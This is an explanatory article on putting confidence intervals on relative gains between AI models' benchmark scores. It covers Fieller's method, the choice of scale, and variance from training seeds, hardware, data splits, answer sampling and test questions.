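# Confidence intervals for how much one AI model beats another: Fieller's method with training-run and test-question variance

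## What a relative gain is and what it describes

A relative gain is how much better one AI model scores than another, as a proportion of the other's score. If one model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly and a newer one answers 46%, the relative gain is 6/40, or 15%. Research papers and product announcements often report such figures, as in "15% better" or "twice the score". Both models' scores would have been somewhat different if the models had been trained again or tested on other questions, so a relative gain needs its own margin of error. The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus some amount, can fail when the estimate is a ratio.

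In 1940, Edgar Fieller published a method for putting confidence limits on the ratio of two averages. Researchers who compare the potency of a drug with that of a standard drug use it routinely, as do health economists. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists, found it largely unknown in psychology and neuroscience, although researchers there often divide one noisy measurement by another. Evaluations of AI models also need limits on a ratio when they report a percentage change, because any percentage change is a ratio.

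### Scores, training runs and standard errors

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In the simplest case, a model's benchmark score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Chance affects this score in several ways. Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and goes through the training data in random order. A number called the training seed fixes these random choices, and a training run is one complete training of a model from one seed. A second run with a new seed produces a different model with a slightly different score. Chance also affects which questions end up in the benchmark. Finally, many language models give varying answers to the same question, a source of noise called answer sampling.

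Suppose researchers compare a new method with a baseline. They train five models with each method and test all ten on the same 1,000 questions. The baseline averages 40% and the new method averages 46%.

The standard error measures how uncertain the 40% is. It is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of an estimate over imagined repetitions of the experiment, which differs from the spread of the individual runs. If single runs of a method have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five independent runs has a standard error of 2 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.9 points.

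For a single model that gets a share $s$ of $n$ independently drawn questions right, one answer to each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A model that answers 400 out of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 40%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 37.0% to 43.0%. The multiplier 1.96 is the critical value for 95% confidence in large samples, and it has to be larger when there are only a few runs.

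The "95%" describes the method that produced the interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 37.0 and 43.0 in this one case. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the method's coverage, and it can be lower than the stated 95%. If coverage is only 80%, the intervals are too narrow, and a reader who sees just one of them cannot tell.

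### Six points, 15% or 10%

The two scores in the example can be compared accurately in several ways. The new method is 6 percentage points ahead. It gives 15% more correct answers, since 46/40 = 1.15. This quotient is the score ratio, and the relative gain is the score ratio minus one. The new method also makes 10% fewer errors, since the error rate falls from 60% to 54%.

| Scores, old to new | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Reduction in errors |
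|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 46% | 6 points | 15% | 10% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 points | 5.6% | 50% |
| 31.1% to 77.1% | 46 points | 148% | 67% |

The last row is a real claim. In early 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 and called this "more than double the reasoning performance" of its predecessor. The announcement omitted the predecessor's score, the denominator in this comparison, which the technology news site The Decoder reported as 31.1%.

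Researchers disagree about which denominator is fairer. *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (2019) reports both the relative gain and a "normalized improvement", which divides the gain by the gap between the old score and the maximum. For a score with a maximum of 100%, this equals the relative reduction in errors. By that measure, a rise from 80% to 85% is a 25% improvement and a rise from 90% to 95% is a 50% improvement. The paper treats the second as the greater achievement because so little room for improvement remained. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) instead calculates relative improvements by dividing by the score, on the ground that dividing by the error would inflate small changes on datasets where models are already nearly perfect.

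The objection is sound, but the opposite problem also occurs, because dividing by the baseline score inflates small changes where that score is low. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports an average improvement of 36.1% over direct prompting across 19 pairs of model and benchmark. It notes that this is an average of relative changes, and that a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large one. For example, if one benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% and another from 80% to 84%, the relative gains are 100% and 5%, which average 52.5%. Yet the average score rises only from 41% to 44%, a relative gain of 7.3%.

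The choice of denominator should depend on how the figure will be used. In the running example, someone who has to correct every wrong answer by hand saves 10% of the work, while someone who earns a fixed amount for each right answer earns 15% more. Publishing both raw scores lets readers compute whichever figure they need.

### Which scales allow a ratio

Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. Temperature ratios are meaningful on the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to AI. Training time, energy use and parameter count have a true zero, but a "capability" score from a statistical model of test results has an arbitrary one,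 so only differences between such scores are meaningful.

Shares of correct answers can be compared as a ratio because a share of zero means that the model got nothing right. The ratio describes correct answers on that benchmark. A ratio of 1.15 does not imply that the new model has 1.15 times the ability, nor does twice the score imply twice the "reasoning performance".

Multiple-choice questions weaken even the narrower statement. If each of the 1,000 questions had four options, blind guessing would earn 25%, so the baseline would be 15 points above chance and the new method 21 points, a gain of 40% instead of 15%. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) argues that a scale for tests of mastery that starts at the level of ignorance allows statements such as "twice as far from ignorance", even if it has no natural top. By that reasoning, the 40% is more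 justified as a ratio than the 15%. But it is also less precise, because the same noise now affects a denominator of 15 instead of 40. The reduction in errors does not have this problem. If both models guess blindly whenever they cannot answer a question, the baseline can answer 20% of the questions without guessing and the new method 28%. The remaining share falls from 80% to 72%, which is again a reduction of 10%. The measure used in *Agentic Search Spaces* also has a floor set by chance, since AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases, is 0.5 for random guessing.

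Elo ratings, which come from chess and now also rank chatbots, are a worse case for relative gains because the predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. A model rated 1,200 should beat one rated 1,000 about 76% of the time, and so should a model rated 2,200 against one rated 2,000. The relative gain is 20% for the first pair and 10% for the second, although the predicted odds are the same. Composite scores that include Elo ratings have the same problem. Version 5.0 of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a widely used ranking of language models, averages nine evaluations and gives 15% of the weight to one based on Elo. However the company rescales that part, its zero is set by convention, so "20% more intelligent" on such an index has no clear meaning.

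Capability scales fitted to many benchmarks at once have the same defect. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the predicted score depends on a model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged but alter the ratios of capabilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some measurement researchers defend comparing the odds of a correct answer as a partial solution. In the running example, the odds go from 40:60 to 46:54, a rise of 28%. Others reply that the fitted ability scale behind such comparisons is only a convenience, because any stretching of it that keeps the models in the same order is equally valid.

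*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) measures ability in bits relative to a reference language model. Comparing scores from two reference models can test whether this scale has a true zero. If it does, the two sets of scores should differ only by a constant factor, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine do, with no offset like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The fitted offsets were +7, +1 and −3 bits, and each confidence interval included zero. This is compatible with a ratio scale but does not establish one.

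When a language model acts as judge, the relative gain in its scores depends on where the scale starts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found such benchmarks using ranges of 1–10, 0–5 and 0–100. On a 1–10 scale, a rise from 4 to 8 looks like a doubling. If the scale is shifted to start at zero, the same rise is from 3 to 7, a factor of 2.3. Differences only need to be rescaled, so a difference of 0.2 points on a 1–10 scale equals 0.11 points on a 0–5 scale.

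Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It has a zero, but no model can reach it on ordinary text, because no model can be certain of every next word. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 is a reduction of 5%. If the lowest achievable loss were 1.7, the avoidable part would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, or by a third. Nobody knows the exact lowest achievable loss, so the percentage reduction in avoidable loss depends on the value assumed for it.

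### What the interval is about

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated, so its value depends on what would change between repetitions. To settle this for a comparison of AI models, we must decide whether the claim is about one trained model or the training procedure that produced it, and whether it is about this exact test or the wider population of similar questions.

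In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished a trained model from its training procedure with an experiment on BERT, an influential early language model. Studies of such models often test only one trained copy. They trained 25 new copies of BERT with nearly the same procedure as the original, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this, but a researcher who had tested only the original could have attributed a strength or weakness of that copy to the training procedure.

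A relative gain can describe two trained models or the procedures that trained them, and the right reading depends on the decision being made. A company choosing between two finished models will use those very models, so seeds don't matter to it. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt a new training method will train again with new seeds, so it needs to know about the procedure. When training is so expensive that developers do it once, the data support only a claim about the model.

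A claim about accuracy can likewise concern either the test's own questions or the population they come from. *New Report*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 400 of these 1,000 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 40%, with a standard error of zero. The standard error of 1.5 points computed earlier applies to generalized accuracy, which treats the questions as a sample from what Miller calls an unseen "super-population". Intervals for generalized accuracy are therefore wider. NIST, which analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

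| The claim concerns | These exact questions | The population of such questions |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model | answer sampling | answer sampling, choice of questions |
| The training procedure | answer sampling, training seeds | answer sampling, training seeds, choice of questions |

The cells list the sources of variation that an interval has to include. Their sizes are measured afterwards, but leaving out any of these sources makes the interval too narrow, whatever its size. Mixed cases are also common. Sellam and colleagues describe comparisons of a training procedure with a single fixed model, where only the training procedure's score varies with the seed. The fixed model's score still varies with the choice of questions if the claim reaches beyond the test.

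Adding training runs cannot make up for too few test questions, or vice versa. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variation between runs, which only additional runs can average out, from the noise due to test items, which a larger test reduces. When all runs share one test, the questions may happen to suit the new method. That advantage persists however many times the researchers retrain, and the variation between runs does not reveal it. Resampling the questions can account for this kind of luck, but testing whether the benchmark represents the work people care about requires several benchmarks.

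Knopov and Shvai consider benchmark comparisons to be usually about the difference on the particular test used. NIST observes that evaluators often want to draw conclusions about the larger set of questions. The wording of a claim should determine which interval to report. "15% more correct answers on these 1,000 questions" is a claim about the test, while "15% better at mathematics" is about the larger set and so requires the wider interval.

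The draw of test questions can change the relative gain even when it leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. Suppose an easy set of questions raises both methods' scores by 2 points, from 40% and 46% to 42% and 48%. The gap is still 6 points, but the relative gain drops from 15% to 14.3%. A hard set that lowers both scores by 2 points raises the relative gain to 15.8%. An equal shift in points cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the ratio stays the same only if both scores are multiplied by the same factor.

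The ± symbol alone doesn't show any of these choices, so authors have to state them. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces an author checklist that requires researchers to name the factors of variability behind their error bars, such as the initialization or the split between training and test data, and to say whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

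### Why a ratio of noisy scores behaves badly

Suppose the new method's score is exactly 46% and the baseline's true score is 40%, but the baseline is measured as either 10 points too low or 10 points too high, with equal probability. The score ratio is then either 46/30 = 1.53 or 46/50 = 0.92. The true ratio is 1.15, so the first estimate is 0.38 too high and the second is 0.23 too low. Because errors of equal size in the denominator change the ratio by unequal amounts, the ratio has a skewed distribution with a long upper tail. It is also biased upward, since the two estimates average 1.23.

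For small errors, a standard approximation gives the size of the bias. Write $\bar{x}$ for the baseline's measured average and $\bar{y}$ for the new method's, and let $x$ and $y$ be their true values. Then

$$E\!\left[\frac{\bar{y}}{\bar{x}}\right] \approx \frac{y}{x}\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})}{x^2} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{x},\bar{y})}{xy}\right),$$

where $E$ stands for the average over repetitions, $\mathrm{Var}$ for the squared standard error, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ for the covariance, which measures how far the two estimates err together. With a standard error of 1.5 points on a score of 40% and no covariance, the bias turns a true gain of 15% into an average of about 15.2%. That is too little to worry about. Franz reports that the corrections statisticians have proposed do not seem to do much better in practice than the plain quotient, and that larger samples shrink the problem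 anyway.

The approximation hides the fact that the ratio has no finite mean or variance if its denominator follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that averages tend towards. A bell curve never reaches zero height, so the denominator always has some probability of falling near zero. There the ratio grows like $1/x$, and the area under $1/x$ between zero and any positive number is infinite. The rare, enormous values contribute an infinite amount to the average, however improbable they are. Franz explains that what analysts call the mean of such a ratio is a "pseudo" value, which they obtain by cutting off the part of the distribution where the denominator is near zero.

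The extreme case is the ratio of two independent normal quantities that both have a true value of zero. This ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. If the two quantities have equal spread, half of all ratios lie between −1 and 1, but about 6% lie beyond ±10 and 0.6% lie beyond ±100. Averaging the ratios from many repetitions does not help, because the mean of a thousand independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value. The ratio of two benchmark scores is seldom close to this case, but a small gain divided by a small gap between two models can be.

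Real scores cannot fall below zero, and a baseline of 40% with a standard error of 1.5 points is more than 26 standard errors above it, so the missing mean has little practical effect there. It does matter for a baseline model that gets 2% of 100 hard questions right. Such a model would score zero on about 13% of fresh sets of 100 questions, leaving the ratio undefined. On many other sets it would get one question right, making the ratio twice what it should be.

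The true score ratio is still well defined whenever the baseline's true score is above zero, because it is one fixed number divided by another. The problem is only with the distribution of its estimate, and Fieller's method avoids it by testing candidate values of the ratio one at a time, without needing the estimate's mean or variance.

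## Measuring how much scores vary across training runs, hardware, data splits and test questions

Fieller's method requires a standard error for each of the two scores, which researchers have to measure. The direct way is to repeat the experiment while changing only one thing, such as the training seed. The standard deviation of the resulting scores shows how much that one source makes them vary. If the experiments don't vary a source, the measured spread leaves it out, even if its effect is large.

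| Source | What to vary | What to hold fixed | What stays hidden otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | initial weights, order of the data | data, settings, hardware, test questions | whether one training run was lucky |
| Hardware and rounding | type and number of chips, batch size, numerical precision | trained model, prompts, test questions | whether another laboratory would get the same score |
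| Data split | which examples go to training and which to testing | training seed, settings | dependence on one division of the data |
| Answer sampling | the seed that picks the answers | trained model, prompts, temperature, test questions | luck in single answers |
| Test questions | the questions, usually by resampling them | trained model and its recorded answers | luck in which questions the test contains |

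Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied this design to five tasks from the years before chatbots: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks for BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They retrained the model 200 times for each source of variation within training. The experiments used about eight years of GPU time. The choice of data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the standard deviation from initial weights could still be up to 71% of that from the choice of data.

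Two hundred repetitions determine a standard deviation to within about 10%. Language models cost far more to train, so studies of them often have only three to five repetitions. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value with five repetitions, and 0.5 to 6.3 times with three.

### Training seeds

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) further trained existing language models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes by their scores on 1,000 Greek questions. After several weeks of interpreting the differences, they ran one recipe three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any difference they had measured between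 recipes.

They compare this with a sampling error of ±3.4 points from the choice of questions, and conclude that training variance is roughly twice as large. A simple proportion of 1,000 answers has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so the ±3.4 is presumably a 95% margin, equivalent to a standard error of about 1.7. On that reading, the standard deviation between runs is about two and a half times as large. But three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points, so it is safer to conclude that training noise was larger than sampling error than that it was twice as large.

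The three scores also don't look normally distributed. Two are nearly equal, while the third run lost about 20 points on logic questions and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. If one run in three fails like this, a standard deviation describes the risk poorly, and an average over five runs depends heavily on how many of them fail.

Random seeds also affect results in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a voice agent's completion rate on one set of tasks from 48% to 73±5% across seeds. If we treat the 48% as exact, the relative gain is 52% at a completion rate of 73%, 42% at 68% and 63% at 78%.

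Variation between random seeds can hide small differences between methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal activity into separate features. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics at ten points during training. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the variants. On nine others, each seed produced a different winner, so with only one run per variant, the winner would have depended on the seed.

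How much the training seed matters also depends on the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed had no effect of its own, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher than 5% on NQ, a question-answering test, and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

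When each trained model answers every question once, the spread between runs reflects both the seed and the randomness in sampling answers. Separating the two requires several answers per question from every model. To save compute, some researchers use successive checkpoints of a single run in place of retrained models.

### Hardware and numerical precision

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, a fixed model's answer to the same question can change with the hardware, because computers round numbers and the rounded result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

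For example, BF16, a common number format for running language models, has steps of about 0.0078 just above 1. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. If the computer instead adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. The type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the work, and the batch size (how many questions they process together) can all change the order of the additions.

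Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They did this in BF16 and in two more precise formats, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for two of the models on two mathematics tests.

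| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24, 30 questions | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500, 500 questions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24, 30 questions | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500, 500 questions | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its two most probable next tokens are often nearly tied, so a tiny rounding error can change which one ranks first. In one case, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. The rest of the answer can differ after such a swap, and a long answer has many tokens where a swap can occur.

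The variation resembles that from ordinary answer sampling. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from the same DeepSeek model on AIME'24 with ten seeds and found a standard deviation of 6.3 points. That is compatible with the 9.2 points in the table, since ten or twelve repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For such a model, greedy decoding in BF16 only hides the noise of answer sampling until someone else runs the test. Running both models on the same hardware does not cancel this noise, because their answers diverge at different places. FP32 removes almost all of it, with standard deviations below 0.4 points for all four models on the two tests above and an easy programming test. FP32 uses more memory, but Yuan and colleagues reduce the extra memory by storing the model's weights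 in 16 bits and computing in 32.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters. Accuracy on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 points for another, even after averaging over several seeds. Answer sampling probably explains part of this. If each average covered ten seeds, the paper's default for this test, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by 4 to 5 points even on identical hardware.

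Hardware also affects the scores of agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps, for example by writing and running code. An agent can fail because it runs out of time or memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. This gap equals the difference between the two methods in the running example. Repeating the test on the same setup would not reveal or reduce it, because the limits stay the same each time. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench therefore sets its time, processor and memory limits by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the scores.

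### Data splits and tuning

Many machine-learning projects split one dataset into training and test examples. To measure how much the split affects scores, researchers redraw it, retrain the model with the same seed and test again. Bouthillier and colleagues drew each training set at random from the full dataset, allowing repeats, and tested on the examples that were not drawn.

This procedure changes both the trained model and the test set. On the three classification tasks, the spread roughly matched the formula $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ from the previous section, with $n$ as the number of test examples. The formula covers only the variation from which examples land in the test set, so the small test sets explain most of the spread, and differences between the training sets seem to have mattered less.

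The choice of training settings, such as the learning rate, is another source of variance. Researchers usually choose these settings by trying many combinations on a validation set, which is data they hold back for this purpose, and the search is partly random. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 20 independent searches with each of three search methods, keeping the other seeds fixed. On average, the searches caused as much variance as the initial weights did. In the running example, all five training runs of a method would use the settings from one search, so the spread of their scores would not include this variance.

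Two sources of variation can give nearly the same average accuracy but different risks of a bad run. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2026) varied one source at a time over 500 to 1,000 runs per setting. For one model, which identifies characters from *The Simpsons* in images, mean accuracy was 87.4% when they varied the seed of the settings search and 87.2% when they varied the random alterations to the training images. They also used 25 runs of each kind to estimate the accuracy that the worst tenth of runs fall below. The interval for that estimate was 87.0% to 87.3% for the settings search and 86.0% to 86.8% for the altered images.

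Developers of large language models usually train on one large collection of text and test on benchmarks with fixed questions, so they have no split to redraw. The chance variation that would come from the test examples in a split comes instead from which questions the benchmark includes, and developers don't measure how a different sample of training text would change the scores.

### Answer sampling

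To measure how much answer sampling changes scores, researchers ask a fixed model the same questions repeatedly with different sampling seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this 20 times for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using AIME'24, AMC'23 (40 questions) and MATH500. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two small tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23.

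The upper figure of 15 points is too high for a standard deviation. If answers to the 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation is at most 9.1 points, and it is that high only when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The paper's results table, based on three or ten seeds, lists no standard deviation above 9.0 points. The 15 points are probably a gap between high and low scores.

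Even the smaller values can create an apparent improvement. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If one run of this model scores one standard deviation above the average and another scores one below, their scores are 33.5% and 23.9%, a relative gain of 40% between identical models. Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested Open-RS1, a version of this model with further training, whose developers had reported strong gains. It averaged 28.9%, 0.2 points above the original model.

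Scores are steadier on larger tests, but they still vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

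The spread of total scores is an inefficient way to measure answer sampling. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly, the standard error from answer sampling, with one answer to each of $n$ questions, is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{answers}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Researchers can estimate each term from repeated answers to that question. Wang simulated five answers to each of 100 questions, with each answer equally likely to be right or wrong. Variance estimates based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual questions. The error in the estimated standard deviation was about 35% using total scores and 2% using individual questions. Estimating question by question requires the randomness in the answers to be independent across questions. It fails for training seeds because one seed affects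 many questions.

Temperature, prompt wording and answer length are settings that researchers should fix and report rather than treat as noise. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average accuracy by up to 15 points. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model at 26.6% and lowered another from 22.2% to 17.7%, though with only three seeds each.

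Some evaluations give different scores when repeated on the same model. Chanin scored one fixed sparse autoencoder five times on each metric. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean on the least noisy metrics and 23% on one whose mean was only 0.094. For a relative gain, this percentage matters more than the absolute spread. A single score with 23% noise is only about four standard errors above zero, which makes it a poor denominator.

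### Test questions

Rerunning a test does not reveal the noise from the choice of questions, so researchers estimate it from the differences between the questions they have. One method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions from the test at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. Another is to calculate the variance of the success chances $p_i$ across questions and divide it by $n$. When each $p_i$ is estimated by $\hat p_i$, the share of correct answers among only $K$ answers, randomness in the answers inflates the variance across questions. Researchers correct for this by subtracting the average of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, divided by $K-1$, from that variance. In Wang's test on two similar models, with five answers per question, omitting the correction caused an error of about 70% in the variance of their difference, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

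When a model answers each question once, the earlier standard error formula, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ for a model with accuracy $s$, includes noise from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. For a baseline model at 40%, the standard error is 1.5 points. All of it comes from the choice of questions if the model always gets the same 400 right, or from answer sampling if the model has a 40% chance of getting each question right.

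Real models lie in between. Wang found that a model's chances of answering each question correctly roughly follow a U-shaped Beta distribution with parameters $s$ and $1-s$, so the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The distribution's variance is $s(1-s)/2$, so half the variance in a single score comes from the questions and half from the answers. For the baseline at 40%, each source contributes 1.1 points of noise.

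Sampling more answers per question reduces only the noise from answer sampling. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, took 32 answers per question from a model that scored 32.5% on AIME'24. By Wang's curve, this would cut the standard error from answer sampling from about 6 points to 1, but the standard error from having only 30 questions would stay at about 6. They bootstrapped over the questions to measure the uncertainty of their comparisons.

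A second edition of a test gives a more direct check. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models on both AIME'24 and AIME'25, with ten seeds for each. On AIME'24, the model LIMR scored 30.7% and the model it was trained from scored 20.7%, a relative gain of 48%. On AIME'25, LIMR scored 7.8% and the original model scored 8.7%, a relative loss of 10%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such reversals to overfitting, meaning that training fitted the model too closely to the older test. Each edition has only 30 questions, so chance differences between the two sets of questions could also explain part of the reversal. Resampling the AIME'24 questions could not have revealed overfitting, because every resample draws from the same 30 questions.

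### Why the studies disagree about the largest source

Test size accounts for much of the disagreement. Noise from questions and answers falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, with a combined standard error of up to 9.1 points on 30 questions, 1.6 on 1,000 and 0.5 on 10,000. A training-seed effect that changes many answers in the same direction, like the collapse on logic questions in the Greek experiment, does not shrink this way. Answer sampling can therefore be the largest source of variation on the 30 questions of AIME'24, while the training seed is the largest on 1,000 Greek questions.

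Temperature affects how much of the noise comes from the questions and how much from sampling the answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. The image classifiers in Bouthillier and colleagues' study gave a fixed answer to each example, so their ranking could not include answer sampling.

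The answer also depends on whether a study measures a single score or the difference between two. If two models find the same questions hard, an unusually hard test lowers both scores, so much of the question noise cancels in the difference, but the answer noise does not. Wang measured differences across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise was usually larger than question noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. Bouthillier and colleagues measured single scores, which include all of the question noise.

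Question noise cancels most when the two models are closely related. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the question noise was about a sixth of the answer noise. On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, the two models' errors are closer to independent, so less of the noise cancels. Cancellation helps the ratio of two scores less than their difference, because adding the same number of points to both scores still changes the ratio.

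None of these studies isolates the effect of model size. On AIME'24, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured standard deviations of 4.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.3 for its 7-billion-parameter counterpart, but ten seeds are too few to distinguish the two values. The effect of accuracy is clearer. Wang found that more accurate models have chances of answering each question correctly that are closer to 0 or 1, so answer sampling contributes a smaller share of the noise in a single score.

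The largest source of noise can also change within one experiment as researchers average over more runs. Suppose the baseline's five training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points from their seeds alone, and each trained model answers the 1,000 questions once. For one run, seed noise is the largest at 2 points, while answer noise and question noise are 1.1 points each. Averaging over the five runs reduces seed noise to 0.9 points and answer noise to 0.5. Question noise stays at about 1.1 points and is now the largest, because all five models answered the same questions.

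## Combining the sources of variation into one standard error for each model

Fieller's method requires the two mean scores and three other numbers: the variance of the baseline's mean (its squared standard error), the variance of the new method's mean, and the covariance of the two means. How to calculate these three depends on which questions each run was tested on.

Most evaluations test the model from every training run on the same questions, which statisticians call a crossed design. A nested design uses a separate set of questions for each run.

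### When every run answers the same questions

Let $z_{ri}$ be the result of run $r$ on question $i$, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For one method, this result splits into four parts:

$$z_{ri} = \mu + a_r + b_i + e_{ri}.$$

$\mu$ is the method's true mean score. The run effect $a_r$ is how much better run $r$ is than an average run on questions in general. The question effect $b_i$ is how much easier question $i$ is than an average question. The remainder $e_{ri}$ is the interaction, which is whatever is specific to this run on this question. For example, one seed may produce a model that correctly answers a question that the other runs get wrong. If each model answers each question only once, the interaction also includes the noise from answer sampling. This split works whenever runs and questions are drawn at random, so the scores don't have to follow a normal distribution.

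The mean score averages over $R$ runs and $n$ questions. It contains $R$ different run effects, $n$ different question effects and $Rn$ different interactions, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{Rn}.$$

If the two methods use separate seeds, their means err together only because of the shared questions. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two methods' question effects. The covariance is then

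$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_{\text{question},x}\,\sigma_{\text{question},y}}{n}.$$

Because a shared error cancels only partly in a ratio, Fieller's method needs the covariance as a separate input.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these components for small agents that search a grid for a red ball, with maps in place of questions. For an agent without memory, the variance was 0.0032 between seeds, 0.0911 between maps and 0.0184 for the interaction. Replaying the same agent on the same map added 0.1313, which most language-model evaluations cannot separate from the interaction. With 30 seeds and 64 maps, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for a claim about those 64 maps and 4.0 points for a claim about new maps. Variation between maps alone would give 3.8 points, so training more agents would hardly reduce the standard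 error for new maps.

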